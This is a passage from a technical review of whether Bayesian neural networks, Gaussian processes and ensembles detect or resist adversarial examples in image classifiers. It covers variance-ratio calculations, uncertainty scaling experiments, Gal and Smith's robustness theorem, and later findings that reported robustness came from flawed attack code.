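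Garg and colleagues show that a different assumption also works. Two random points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius $r$ are almost always about $r\sqrt{2}$ apart, so the typical distance is 1.41 on the inner sphere, 1.84 on the outer one and 1.64 between the two. Linking every pair closer than a threshold just above 1.41 therefore joins all the inner points to each other and leaves the outer points with no links. Small changes to a new point don't affect this pattern. Garg and colleagues argue that building features from such links gives a nearly perfect and robust classifier from a modest amount of data.

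### Natural inputs that are far from the training data

The argument assumes that extra natural data land near the natural input in question, as they did on the line, but on a high-dimensional surface they may not. Halving the radius of a ball while keeping the same number of training points in it takes about twice as much data on a line, but about 1,000 times as much on a ten-dimensional surface. Lederer and colleagues' condition still holds in the limit, but convergence can be extremely slow.

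For example, suppose the training points lie on a unit sphere in 500 dimensions, in directions that are all perpendicular to each other. A few hundred random points would be arranged in roughly this way. The natural test input is another point on the sphere, perpendicular to all the training points. The artificial input lies in the same direction as the natural one, but at a distance of 1.15 from the centre. With a length scale of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, the formulas give these results.

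| Training points | Variance at the natural input | Variance at the artificial input | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| 400 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 1.16 |

Forty times as much data barely changed the ratio, because the natural input is far from all the training points too. With many more points than dimensions, some would be closer to it and its variance would fall further, but the ratio would grow as it did on the line only if the data were dense around the natural input. The effect may therefore depend on how many independent ways natural images vary, and on whether the kernel assigns high similarity to images that differ in those ways.

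### A kernel that doesn't register the change

Gal and Smith warn that a Gaussian process may increase its uncertainty "too slowly or not at all" away from the data, depending on the kernel. For the same artificial input on the line, making the length scale ten times longer reduces the ratio after 100 observations from 87 to 1.9. The kernel then treats the two inputs as nearly identical, so observing one removes most of the uncertainty about the other.

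In the linear model, the score's variance can even fall if there is no constant term, because it is then proportional to the square of the input's size. Dimming every pixel of an image by half cuts the score's variance to a quarter, and the variance is zero for a blank image, even if every training image contained a digit.

A long length scale doesn't always make the classifier vulnerable to adversarial examples, because it also makes the posterior mean change slowly. Gal and Smith suggest a general relation between how fast a Bayesian network's output can change and how uncertain it is, but they leave this as a hypothesis.

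The variance can also differ from the actual error. Lederer and colleagues note that the posterior variance equals the expected squared error of the posterior mean if the true function is a random draw from the prior. The real rule that assigns digits to images is not drawn from a Gaussian process. If the kernel assumes a smoother rule than the real one, the variance can be tiny at an artificial input where the prediction is wrong.

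### From a rising ratio to a threshold

A detector needs one threshold for all inputs, but the variance ratio compares an artificial input only with its own original. Suppose two natural inputs lie far apart on the line. The first has 100 observations and a variance of 0.001. The second, perhaps an unusual style of handwriting, has one observation and a variance of 0.091. The artificial input beside the first has a variance of 0.087, which is 87 times that of its original, but any threshold that accepts the unusual natural input also accepts the artificial one.

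Ten times as much data at both places would solve this problem. The natural variances would fall to 0.0001 and 0.0099, while the artificial ones would stay above 0.086, so a threshold of 0.05 would separate them. But collecting more data also brings in new kinds of unusual input, each with few similar examples at first. Whether a threshold works depends on how the variance is distributed across all natural inputs, particularly at the high end, and on how many of them the user can tolerate rejecting.

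A fixed threshold can also stop working as the training set grows, as in the earlier example with a threshold of 0.15. In the linear model, a natural input might have the value 1 in the coordinate with $\lambda = 1$ and 0 in the coordinate with $\lambda = 0.001$. The attacker moves it by 0.5 along the second coordinate.

| Training inputs | Natural variance | Artificial variance | Ratio | Result with a threshold of 0.1 |
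|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.237 | 24 | flagged |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0228 | 228 | accepted |

Resetting the threshold using new natural inputs would fix this. If the two coordinates are normally distributed, about 99% of natural inputs have a variance below 0.001 with 10,000 training inputs. A threshold of 0.001 would therefore reject only about 1% of natural inputs and easily flag the artificial one.

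Cardelli and colleagues' ratios for three digits aren't enough to locate such a threshold. Locating it would require the variances themselves, at each training size, for both a large sample of natural digits and the altered digits that attacks produce.

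## Tests of the data-size argument in neural networks

The exact calculations for the data-size argument used Gaussian processes and linear models, but most classifiers are neural networks, whose uncertainty researchers can only approximate. Fellaji and Pennerath measured how this approximate uncertainty changes with training set size in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024). On CIFAR-10, more training data sometimes increased the uncertainty, and photographs from an unrelated dataset sometimes had lower uncertainty than ordinary test images.

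### Low uncertainty with few training images

Fellaji and Pennerath first trained ensembles of ten ResNet18 image recognition networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 and measured model uncertainty by mutual information. Average uncertainty on test images rose as the training set grew to 1,000 images, then fell as it grew further. Below 1,000 images, the uncertainty was also uninformative because it was about the same for images the ensemble classified correctly and those it misclassified.

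They then also varied the networks' width, using simpler, fully connected networks with two hidden layers. For each combination of width and training size, they estimated uncertainty with an ensemble of ten networks and with 30 passes of Monte Carlo dropout.

On MNIST, uncertainty fell with more data at every width, as the argument requires. It also fell as the networks became wider. The researchers had expected it to rise, because a network with more weights can fit the same data in more ways.

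Neither trend was consistent on CIFAR-10. The table describes the results at the four corners of the grid, with SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, as the unrelated dataset.

| Network | Training set | Uncertainty on CIFAR-10 test images | Uncertainty on SVHN images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Small | high | not clearly lower than on CIFAR-10 |
| Narrow | Large | low | lower than on CIFAR-10 |
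| Wide | Small | low | lower than on CIFAR-10 |
| Wide | Large | high | higher than on CIFAR-10 |

The third row is the "hole". Many different wide networks can fit a few hundred photographs, so an exact posterior should be broad, but the ten trained networks gave similar outputs. Poor accuracy doesn't explain this similarity, since for a given training set the wider networks were somewhat more accurate than the narrow ones.

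### Images from another dataset

For networks trained on MNIST, the foreign images came from FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The clothing images had higher average uncertainty than digits at every width and training size, although the gap narrowed as the networks in the ensembles got wider.

On CIFAR-10, the effect of extra data depended on the network's width. In wide networks, it turned a negative uncertainty gap between foreign and natural images into a positive one, as the argument predicts. In narrow networks, it did the opposite. Uncertainty fell on natural images but ended up even lower on foreign ones. Fellaji and Pennerath had no explanation for this second failure.

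These experiments test the argument only partly, because foreign images are not small perturbations of natural ones. Foreign images should be an easier case, since in the exact calculation with training data on a line, an input three length scales away keeps more than 99.9% of its prior variance however much data the line contains. The failures on CIFAR-10 therefore suggest similar failures on altered images, which are much closer to the training data. The success on MNIST doesn't show that uncertainty would also be high for a digit with a few changed pixels. The experiments also compared averages over two test sets, rather than an image with its own neighbourhood.

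### Ensembles trained to disagree

In a follow-up, Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, proved that an exact posterior obeys the data-size rule on average. Let $Y$ be the label of a test input, $Y'$ the label of a new training example and $\omega$ the model's weights. Then

$$I(Y;\omega \mid \mathcal{D}) - \mathbb{E}\big[I(Y;\omega \mid \mathcal{D}, Y')\big] = I(Y;Y' \mid \mathcal{D}) \ge 0.$$

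The left side is the expected fall in model uncertainty. It equals the information one label carries about the other, which can't be negative. The proof relies on the two labels being independent once the weights are known. The result holds at every input, so it doesn't show whether model uncertainty falls faster at natural inputs or artificial ones.

Fellaji and colleagues conclude that the violations must come from a poor approximation of the posterior, but a bad prior could also cause some of them. The theorem averages over new labels drawn from the model's own predictions, and real labels may be more surprising. Suppose an exact posterior gives one model a weight of 99% and another 1%. The first gives class 1 a probability of 0.01 at some input, and the second gives it 0.99. The mutual information is 0.06 bits. If a new example at that input then turns out to be class 1, which had a 2%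 chance under the posterior, the two models become equally probable and the mutual information rises to 0.92 bits.

Their remedy changes what the networks do when there is little evidence. Ordinary training gives the members of an ensemble no reason to differ, so with few data their outputs can all be similar. A "conflictual" ensemble contains one network for each class, and each network slightly favours its own class $c$. It minimises

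$$L_c = -\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}} \big[\log p_\omega(y \mid x) + \lambda \log p_\omega(c \mid x)\big],$$

with $\lambda = 0.05$. This is equivalent to adding one fake example of class $c$ for every 20 real examples.

They compared these ensembles with ordinary ones on three datasets, again using fully connected networks. For SVHN and CIFAR-10, the inputs were features from a pretrained network instead of raw pixels. Each larger training set contained all the smaller ones. The table shows how often moving to the next larger training set reduced average uncertainty on test images, and how often moving to the next wider network increased it. The detection score is the chance that a foreign image has higher uncertainty than a natural one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The score is averaged over all widths and training set sizes.

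| Training data | Falls with data: ordinary | Falls with data: conflictual | Rises with width: ordinary | Rises with width: conflictual | Detection: ordinary | Detection: conflictual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 100% | 0% | 96.2% | 88.3% | 86.2% |
| SVHN | 88.3% | 96.7% | 17.3% | 98.1% | 77.2% | 78.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.7% | 98.3% | 15.4% | 100% | 69.1% | 74.2% |

The new loss corrected both trends without reducing accuracy, although it was not designed to correct the second. Detection of foreign images improved clearly only on CIFAR-10 and got slightly worse on MNIST. A steady fall in uncertainty on natural images therefore does not necessarily improve detection of foreign ones.

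The method also limits how far the ensemble's uncertainty can fall, because the fake examples remain a fixed share of the data. On an image with an unambiguous label, a network that minimises its loss perfectly gives the right class a probability of 95.2% and its own favoured class 4.8%. Ten such networks, one for each class, have a mutual information of about 0.14 bits on every natural image, however many images they train on. The maximum for ten classes is 3.32 bits, so the uncertainty of an artificial input could be at most about 23 times that of a natural one.

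### Later measurements with more data

Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, found a more regular pattern in most of their experiments, where model uncertainty followed a power law, falling by about the same percentage each time the training set doubled. This held for dropout, ensembles and approximate sampling from the posterior. But many of their CIFAR-10 experiments started with 12,500 images, a quarter of the training set, which is far above the point where the ResNet18 ensembles had shown the reverse trend. With dropout and sharpness-aware training, however, uncertainty rose with more data, and it stayed flat when they fine-tuned Phi-2, a language model already trained on a vast amount of text.

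Rosso and colleagues also tested networks on CIFAR-10-C, which contains CIFAR-10 test images degraded by noise, blur and other corruptions. These are closer to adversarial examples than house numbers are, because each one starts as a natural image from CIFAR-10. Uncertainty on them also followed a power law. For the data-size argument to hold, it must fall more slowly than on clean images. If uncertainty were proportional to $N^{-0.5}$ on clean images and $N^{-0.3}$ on corrupted ones, going from 12,500 to 50,000 training images would raise the ratio of corrupted-image to clean-image uncertainty by 32%. With equal exponents, the ratio would not change. They averaged over all types and strengths of corruption, so their results don't give the highest uncertainty near any particular image.

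Theory suggests that the ratio may stop growing. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* contains a theorem that mutual information eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ training examples. If this applies to both a natural and an artificial input, the ratio of their mutual information settles at a constant, as it did for the coordinate with a little variation in the linear model. Rosso and colleagues describe an exception in linearised networks, whose output changes in proportion to small changes in the weights. An input keeps its full prior variance if its output responds only to combinations of weights that don't affect the output at any training input. Such inputs are the network's counterpart of the directions that training data leave open.

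Falling disagreement also doesn't guarantee falling error. In *Beyond the Loss Curve*, Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated animal pictures from a model with known label probabilities, so they could measure how far a classifier's predictions were from the true probabilities. As the training set grew from 100 to 40,000 images, this error fell from 0.160 to 0.026 for a ResNet-18, but only from 0.131 to 0.117 for a vision transformer, another common type of image network. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) use "invisible" for the part of such error that an ensemble's members share. The visible part, which appears as disagreement, changed little with more data after an early phase in their character-level language models.

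A direct test would be to train networks on datasets of different sizes and measure their uncertainty around the same test images. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) evaluates an ensemble on small random perturbations of an input, and researchers could repeat such measurements on these networks. To find the highest uncertainty near each image, they would have to search for it instead of perturbing the image at random.

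### Why wider networks disagree less

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, hypothesizes that uncertainty collapses in large networks because a wide layer, which combines the outputs of many units, may work like an average of many smaller networks' predictions. An ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles, and averages vary less than the things averaged. For example, suppose half of all small networks give an image a probability of 0.99 and half give it 0.01, a variance of 0.24. Averages of 25 such networks, chosen independently, have a variance of just under 0.01, which is 96% lower even though no data was added.

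Kirsch demonstrated the effect with real ensembles by dividing 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups and averaging the predictions within each group. As the groups grew from one network to twelve, they disagreed less on SVHN images, and their disagreement became slightly less useful for detecting those images. The same effect appeared in random forests, which combine many decision trees.

Kirsch then trained ensembles of ten fully connected networks on MNIST at different widths. The narrowest networks had hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and the table gives the other widths as multiples of these. The ratios are calculated from the two averages, and the detection score is defined as before.

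| Width | Accuracy | Mutual information, MNIST | Mutual information, FashionMNIST | Difference | Ratio | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | 0.0397 | 0.228 | 0.188 | 5.7 | 82.4% |
| 4 | 98.6% | 0.0233 | 0.192 | 0.169 | 8.2 | 84.0% |
| 32 | 98.7% | 0.0110 | 0.110 | 0.099 | 10.0 | 84.7% |
| 128 | 98.5% | 0.0096 | 0.110 | 0.100 | 11.5 | 84.8% |

From the narrowest to the widest network, the difference almost halved while the ratio doubled. Ranking images by uncertainty separated the two kinds slightly better in wide networks, even though uncertainty was lower there. A collapse in uncertainty therefore doesn't always make detection worse, but the user has to reset the threshold, as with larger training sets.

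If a wide network contains an ensemble, it should be possible to extract it. Kirsch took a single network of width 64 and trained ten masks, each of which kept some of the network's weights and removed the rest. The ten resulting networks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained ones. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, as Kirsch acknowledges. Training rewarded differences between the masks, so the extraction itself may have created some of the disagreement.

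Kirsch also suggests a link to the theory of infinitely wide networks, in which all starting points supposedly lead to the same trained function. This isn't true in general. The kernel that governs training becomes fixed at infinite width, but the initial function is still random, and training doesn't necessarily remove that randomness far from the data. Infinite width alone doesn't eliminate uncertainty, since the Gaussian processes for the digits still had posterior variance.

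In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) identify another cause, the arithmetic of small ensembles. Suppose nine of ten networks are certain of one class, and the tenth gives another class a probability of 1%. The predictive entropy is 0.0114 bits and the expected entropy is 0.0081, so mutual information is 0.0033, or 29% of the predictive entropy. They prove that, with two classes, this is the largest share possible for any ten predictions with the same predictive entropy, and they conjecture a similar limit for more classes. Larger networks tend to be more confident, so more of their predictions fall in the range where mutual information must be less than half of the predictive entropy.

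The share fell to about 20% as an image network grew from 4 million to 41 million weights, but detection of images from three classes left out of training still improved. Adding networks to the ensemble relaxes the limit.

The decline is slower in language models. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that disagreement scaled as a power of the number of parameters, with exponents between about −0.08 and −0.20, so ten times as many parameters reduced it by only 17% to 37%. By contrast, *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that networks for graph-structured data agreed closely even on shifted inputs, where their errors grew.

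### Why the variance ratio may fall with depth

In the Gaussian process experiment on digits, the variance ratio fell as the kernel's depth increased. Cardelli and colleagues did not explain why. A likely reason is that a deeper kernel separates inputs less. Averaging over more units can't be the cause, since every layer in their model was already infinitely wide.

For a ReLU kernel without bias, the formula given earlier gives the similarity of two inputs after each layer from their similarity after the previous one. Two images with a similarity of 0.50 have 0.61 after one layer, 0.68 after two and 0.74 after three, while a similarity of 0.99 rises only to 0.9903 after one layer. Each layer therefore raises low similarities more than high ones, which makes them more uniform. An altered digit then has nearly the same relation to the training images as the original, so the two have similar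 variances.

Suppose there is one training image, with a noise variance of 0.1. Before the first layer, its similarity is 0.9 to the original image and 0.8 to the altered image. The prior variance is 1 at every depth.

| Layers | Similarity to the original | Similarity to the altered image | Variance at the original | Variance at the altered image | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.910 | 0.827 | 0.248 | 0.378 | 1.52 |
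| 2 | 0.918 | 0.849 | 0.234 | 0.345 | 1.47 |
| 5 | 0.937 | 0.894 | 0.203 | 0.274 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 0.956 | 0.933 | 0.169 | 0.208 | 1.23 |

The ratio falls even though the posterior is exact, so a better approximation wouldn't restore it. But the example doesn't reproduce the whole pattern, because its ratio is still falling at ten layers, whereas the ratios for the digits fell quickly and then levelled off. The difference is probably due to the number of training images or to kernel settings that this example leaves out.

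## Bayesian neural networks: a proof for the ideal case and attacks on real ones

Gal and Smith proved that an idealised Bayesian neural network has no adversarial examples. Their theorem relies on a narrow definition of an adversarial example and a strong assumption about uncertainty. Other researchers argued that averaging over many networks cancels the slopes an attacker would follow, and reported that trained Bayesian networks withstood attacks. A later re-examination found errors in those experiments, and simple attacks defeated every Bayesian network it tested.

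### Only confident errors count

Under Gal and Smith's definition, an altered image is adversarial only if the network is confident about both the original and the altered image but puts them in different classes. They suggest 0.9 as the threshold for confidence. If an alteration lowers the probability of class 1 from 0.97 to 0.15, the label changes, but the network gives class 2 a probability of only 0.85, so the altered image doesn't count as adversarial. A classifier that has to answer every time would still misclassify the altered image, so the theorem suits classifiers that may abstain.

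The proof is for two classes. It assumes that the network's output changes continuously with the input, that no training input has both labels, and that every network in the posterior gives each training input's correct class a probability of exactly 1.

Two stronger conditions concern inputs outside the training set. Under the invariance condition, the architecture gives an input the same output after any transformation that preserves its true label, such as moving a digit slightly to the left. Training on one image therefore also covers its transformed versions. Under the uncertainty condition, mutual information is above 0.47 bits everywhere except in small balls around the training images and their transformed versions. This threshold is the entropy of a prediction split 0.9 to 0.1.

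### From the training points to every other input

In the proof, every network in the posterior gives class 1 a probability of 1 at each training image of class 1, so the average of these probabilities is also 1. Because the average changes continuously, it stays above 0.9 in some ball around the image. By the same argument, each training image of class 2 has a ball around it where the average probability of class 1 stays below 0.1. Inside these balls, the averaged prediction is confident and agrees with the label at the centre, so there are no adversarial examples.

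Outside the balls, the mutual information exceeds 0.47 bits. Predictive entropy is always at least as large as mutual information, so it also exceeds 0.47 bits, which is possible only if the averaged probability lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The network isn't confident about these inputs, so they can't be adversarial examples either.

The proof depends mostly on the uncertainty condition, which comes close to assuming that the network is never confident away from the data. Gal and Smith note that they haven't proved that such a network exists. Read literally, the condition is impossible to meet. At the edge of the region covered by the balls, continuity keeps the average at 0.9 or more, or at 0.1 or less, so the predictive entropy is at most 0.47 bits. The mutual information can't exceed the predictive entropy, but the condition requires it to be higher than 0.47 bits there.

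Using two thresholds fixes this. The threshold for the balls can stay at 0.9, while a prediction counts as confident only above 0.99. The mutual information outside the balls then has to exceed only 0.08 bits. With these thresholds, the network never predicts the wrong class inside a ball and is never confident outside one.

The proof would still work without the invariance condition, but the balls would surround only the original training images, and the network would have high uncertainty on almost every other input. Gal and Smith note that a nearest-neighbour classifier that rejects distant inputs likewise makes no confident errors but rejects most valid inputs.

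### A test on digits of known density

To test these ideas, Gal and Smith needed a data source that let them calculate the probability of each image. They trained a variational autoencoder on MNIST to compress each digit into two numbers and to turn any two numbers into an image. They kept the digits 0, 1 and 4, placed a small Gaussian around each compressed digit, and generated 5,000 training images from the resulting distribution.

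They then trained a Bayesian network with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) and measured its mutual information on images from an evenly spaced grid of number pairs. Uncertainty was strongly related to density, and improbable images had higher mutual information. The grid contains only images that the autoencoder can generate, but an attacker who changes individual pixels can leave that two-dimensional surface. In a separate test on an ordinary network, attacked images became less probable on average as the attack progressed.

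They also attacked the HMC network directly, using a method that won a 2017 competition for adversarial attacks. The table compares the results with those for an ordinary network and for random noise of the same size.

| Largest change per pixel | Network | Labels changed by the attack | Labels changed by noise | Average entropy after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | HMC | 14% | 10% | 0.47 |
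| 0.1 | Ordinary | 52% | 3% | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | HMC | 32% | 23% | 0.59 |
| 0.2 | Ordinary | 97% | 3% | 0.03 |

The attack was only slightly more effective than noise against the HMC network. At the larger size, the attack made the ordinary network give wrong answers with high confidence, while the HMC network's predictions were uncertain. But noise changed far more of the HMC network's labels than the ordinary network's.

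The attack may also have been weaker than it could have been. Gal and Smith drew a new network from the posterior for every gradient calculation, so each step followed the gradient of a single network, and much of that gradient may have been specific to that network. Averaging the predictions of several networks before calculating each gradient would have better estimated the gradient of the posterior's average prediction, which decides the label.

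The data also violated one of the theorem's assumptions, because some generated images lie between two digits and could have either label. The experiment supports the idea that near-exact uncertainty helps, but it isn't a strict test of the theorem.

### Gaps in dropout's uncertainty

HMC is too slow for large networks, so Gal and Smith compared it with Monte Carlo dropout on ordinary MNIST. The mutual information from the two methods was correlated, but dropout's had "holes", regions far from the training data where it fell to zero and HMC's did not.

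They designed an attack to find these holes without using gradients. It measures the network's uncertainty across the grid, picks the low-uncertainty points farthest from the training data, and turns them into images. Of these images, 76% were garbage that the network classified with a probability above 0.9, compared with 60% for a gradient attack. They tried only 15 images, so the difference could be due to chance.

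Combining several dropout networks filled some of the holes. With changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, the competition-winning attack changed 37% of the labels from a single dropout network and 26% of the labels from an ensemble of four. With changes of up to 0.175, it changed 91% and 79%. Gal and Smith report that mutual information had a detection score of 63% on attacked photographs of cats and dogs with one dropout network, and 77% with an ensemble of five.

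Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019) compared inference methods in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, and their results point to the same weakness. They estimated the share of networks in the posterior whose output changes by more than a tolerance $\delta$ somewhere in the neighbourhood. They drew one network at a time and used a verification program to find its highest and lowest outputs over the whole neighbourhood. They stopped when they were 92.5% confident that the estimate was within 0.075 of the true share, which takes at most 292 networks.

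For a single fixed network, the share can only be 0 or 1. If a posterior contains many different functions, the share should change gradually as the neighbourhood grows or the tolerance shrinks. Cardelli and colleagues varied one patch on each of two digits, a 1 and a 7, and found this gradual change with HMC and, to a lesser extent, with variational inference. With dropout, whose behaviour they describe as "almost deterministic", the share jumped between 0 and 1, so nearly all the networks became unstable at about the same point.

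They then ran gradient attacks on 50 images from the full MNIST test set, this time counting how often the label changed. Dropout's results again clustered near 0 and 1, while HMC's were closer to the middle. Dropout did better against weak attacks and HMC against strong ones, although the HMC network was only about 87% accurate before the attacks.

Cardelli and colleagues tailored a separate attack to each network they drew. Their results therefore show how easily an attacker can fool the networks individually, but not whether one altered image would fool their average prediction. The results do suggest that dropout networks disagree too little around an image to meet the uncertainty condition.

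### Slopes that cancel in the average

Another argument for robustness concerns the direction an attacker would follow. The earlier identity for slopes implies that individual networks can be steep where their average is flat. *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) argues that this happens in every direction off the data surface when a network has unlimited width and training data.

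With unlimited data and width, every fully trained network in the posterior gives the right output everywhere on the surface that natural images lie on. Its loss is zero there, so the loss has no slope along the surface. If natural images filled the whole space of images, there would be no other directions to attack. But if the surface has fewer dimensions than that space, a network's loss can still have a slope at right angles to the surface.

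Carbone and colleagues then show that each such network has a counterpart that gives the same outputs on the surface but has the opposite slope off it. An infinitely wide architecture can represent both. Both fit the data perfectly, so with a flat prior they should have equal weight in the posterior, and their slopes should cancel. An attacker who follows the average slope would have no direction to go in. They argue that networks retrained on random resamples of the data shouldn't offer the same protection, because resampling creates variety only along the surface.

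The argument has a gap, because the posterior may not give a network and its counterpart equal weight. If it put 60% of its weight on networks with a slope of 3 and 40% on networks with a slope of −3, the average slope would be 0.6. In *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that the two groups need equal weight. They call the earlier cancellation result a conjecture and prove it for a special case.

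The informative claim is about the gradient of the score, not the loss, and Bortolussi and colleagues prove it. A smooth loss that can't be negative is flat wherever it equals zero. With the label held fixed, even a single perfectly trained network therefore has no loss gradient at a natural image, so there are no gradients to cancel.

### An exact result for Gaussian processes

Their theorem covers Gaussian processes whose training inputs $x_i$ and test input $x$ all lie in a flat subspace. For a kernel of the form $g(x \cdot x_i)$, the posterior mean is a weighted sum

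$$\bar f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, g(x \cdot x_i),$$

where the weights $\alpha_i$ depend on the training data but not on $x$. Its slope in a direction $v$ is

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, g'(x \cdot x_i)\,(v \cdot x_i).$$

If $v$ is perpendicular to the subspace, every $v \cdot x_i$ is zero, so the slope is zero whatever the labels are. A similar calculation works for many kernels that depend on the difference between two inputs. The result holds for any amount of data, and it extends to infinitely wide Bayesian networks because they become Gaussian processes. Bortolussi and colleagues stress that the average slope vanishes but the variance of the slope generally doesn't.

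The theorem requires the subspace to pass through the origin. Suppose a linear model has two inputs, and the second is 1 in every training example. The training points are (1, 1) with a target of 2 and (−1, 1) with a target of 0. A noise-free fit gives both inputs a weight of 1, so changing the second input changes the score even though it never varied in training. If the second input had always been 0, its average weight would have stayed at zero.

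Natural images probably lie on a curved surface rather than in a flat subspace. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the result to hold approximately on a curved surface, because under many kernels only nearby training points influence a prediction, and a small part of the surface is nearly flat. But directions in which the data vary even slightly can still be steep, as in the earlier example with two Gaussian classes.

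A slope of zero also guarantees little change only for very small steps. If the posterior mean at a distance $t$ from the surface were $1 - 20t^2$, its slope would be zero at $t = 0$, but the label would change at a distance of about 0.22. This can't happen with the squared-exponential kernel when the training data lie on a line, as the earlier calculation showed, but the theorem doesn't rule it out for every kernel it covers.

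Bortolussi and colleagues checked the theorem on a regression problem whose data all lie on a diagonal line in a plane. They trained networks with one hidden layer, some with HMC and some in the ordinary way, and measured slopes at 70 points on the line. The noise level is the standard deviation that the HMC model assumes for the targets.

| Training | Slope off the line, 16 units | Slope off the line, 64 units | Slope off the line, 512 units | Slope along the line, 512 units |
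|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, noise level 0.4 | 0.056 | 0.061 | 0.013 | 1.20 |
| HMC, noise level 0.1 | 0.113 | 0.054 | 0.048 | 1.33 |
| Ordinary | 0.434 | 0.261 | 0.123 | 1.53 |

The widest HMC networks had much smaller average slopes off the line than the ordinary network, as the theory predicts. Assuming more noise, which leaves more disagreement among networks sampled from the posterior, reduced the slope further at this width. The slope along the line hardly depended on width. It reflects the function the network had to learn, so averaging doesn't remove it.

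### Reports of robust networks

Carbone and colleagues trained Bayesian networks on two image datasets, MNIST and FashionMNIST, using HMC and variational inference. The average loss gradient shrank as they included more networks from the posterior and settled near zero at about 100 networks. They then attacked 500 images with changes of 0.1 per pixel, using the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one large step, like the attack on the panda photograph, and projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small ones. The table shows the accuracy that remained after each attack and after random changes of the same size.

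| Dataset and inference method | Random changes | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, variational | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| FashionMNIST, HMC | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| FashionMNIST, variational | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

Carbone and colleagues took these results as evidence that vanishing gradients protect the networks. But in three of the four rows, random changes did more damage than either attack. An attacker can always use random changes, so in those rows neither attack found the worst case. The true accuracy under attack can't be higher than the lowest figure in each row, and it could be much lower.

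The researchers also compared more than 1,000 networks. Among those trained with HMC, more accurate networks were more robust to FGSM. Ordinary networks showed the opposite pattern, and results for variational inference were mixed. The researchers used different attack sizes for the three training methods, so the plots don't compare the methods on equal terms.

Bortolussi and colleagues reported less extreme results for networks with one hidden layer. On MNIST, 86.4% of PGD attacks failed against networks trained with HMC, 50.8% against those trained with variational inference and 33.4% against those trained ordinarily. On FashionMNIST, with changes half as large, the figures were 63.9%, 58.1% and 41.0%. ZOO, an attack that estimates the gradient from how the output responds to small changes in the input, was also less effective against the Bayesian networks. But ZOO can't estimate the gradient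 either when a network's probabilities round to exactly 0 or 1, so this result is weaker confirmation than it seems.

### Errors in the attacks

In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) examined the code behind these results and concluded that the apparent robustness came from faulty attacks. One error was to average the gradients of the individual networks' losses. The model's label depends on the averaged prediction, so an attacker should average the predictions before calculating the gradient of the loss.

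Averaging gradients was particularly harmful to the attack because many of the networks gave very large scores. Suppose a network's score for the correct class is 20 higher than for its only rival. Its probability for that class is then about $1 - 2 \times 10^{-9}$, which standard single-precision arithmetic rounds to exactly 1. The calculated loss and gradient are zero, so the attack doesn't change the image, even if the score falls quickly nearby. Dividing the scores by 10 leaves the network's choice of class unchanged but lowers the probability to 0.88, which gives the attack a usable gradient.

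The code also applied the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, twice, first in the networks and then in the loss function. With ten classes, the second softmax turns a probability of 1 for the correct class into 0.23. The loss therefore ranges from 1.46 for a completely correct prediction to 2.46 for a completely wrong one, instead of from zero to infinity.

Feng and colleagues corrected these errors, rescaled the scores and repeated the MNIST experiment with 40 steps of PGD. Accuracy under attack was 2.2% for HMC and 0.07% for variational inference. Carbone and colleagues had reported 97.0% for HMC and 93.8% for variational inference. The near-zero gradients in the original experiments therefore came at least as much from arithmetic as from opposite slopes cancelling.

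They also found mistakes in Smith and Gal's work on using dropout to detect adversarial photographs of cats and dogs. It had the same softmax error, the network used statistics from the test batch that it shouldn't have had, and the code cropped the noisy comparison images incorrectly. After the corrections, rejecting uncertain images worked no better than rejecting images at random, and model uncertainty had no advantage over predictive entropy.

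A third defence, a training penalty proposed by Zhang and colleagues in 2021, had been tested with gradients from one randomly chosen network. Correcting the attacks lowered its accuracy under PGD from 3.6% to 0.04% on MNIST with changes of up to 0.3.

### Attacks on accuracy and on uncertainty

Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks with HMC, dropout and two kinds of variational inference, one approximating the posterior over weights and the other the posterior over functions. The attacker knew each model fully and used ten networks from the posterior at each step. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 on MNIST, 0.1 on FashionMNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the limits researchers use most often.

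To test detection, Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of natural and attacked images and rejected the most uncertain first, measured by predictive entropy. Selective accuracy is the accuracy on the remaining images, averaged over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. Random rejection gives about 50% if the classifier gets all the natural images right and all the attacked ones wrong. They give 87.5% for perfect detection and 12.5% for the worst possible, but this treats the accuracy curve as a straight line. After rejecting a share $r$ of the images, a perfect detector has an accuracy of $0.5/(1-r)$ until it reaches 100%, so the true limits are about 84.7% and 15.3%.

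PGD targets only accuracy. A stronger version, PGD+, uses another 40 steps to lower the network's uncertainty without leaving the neighbourhood of the original image.

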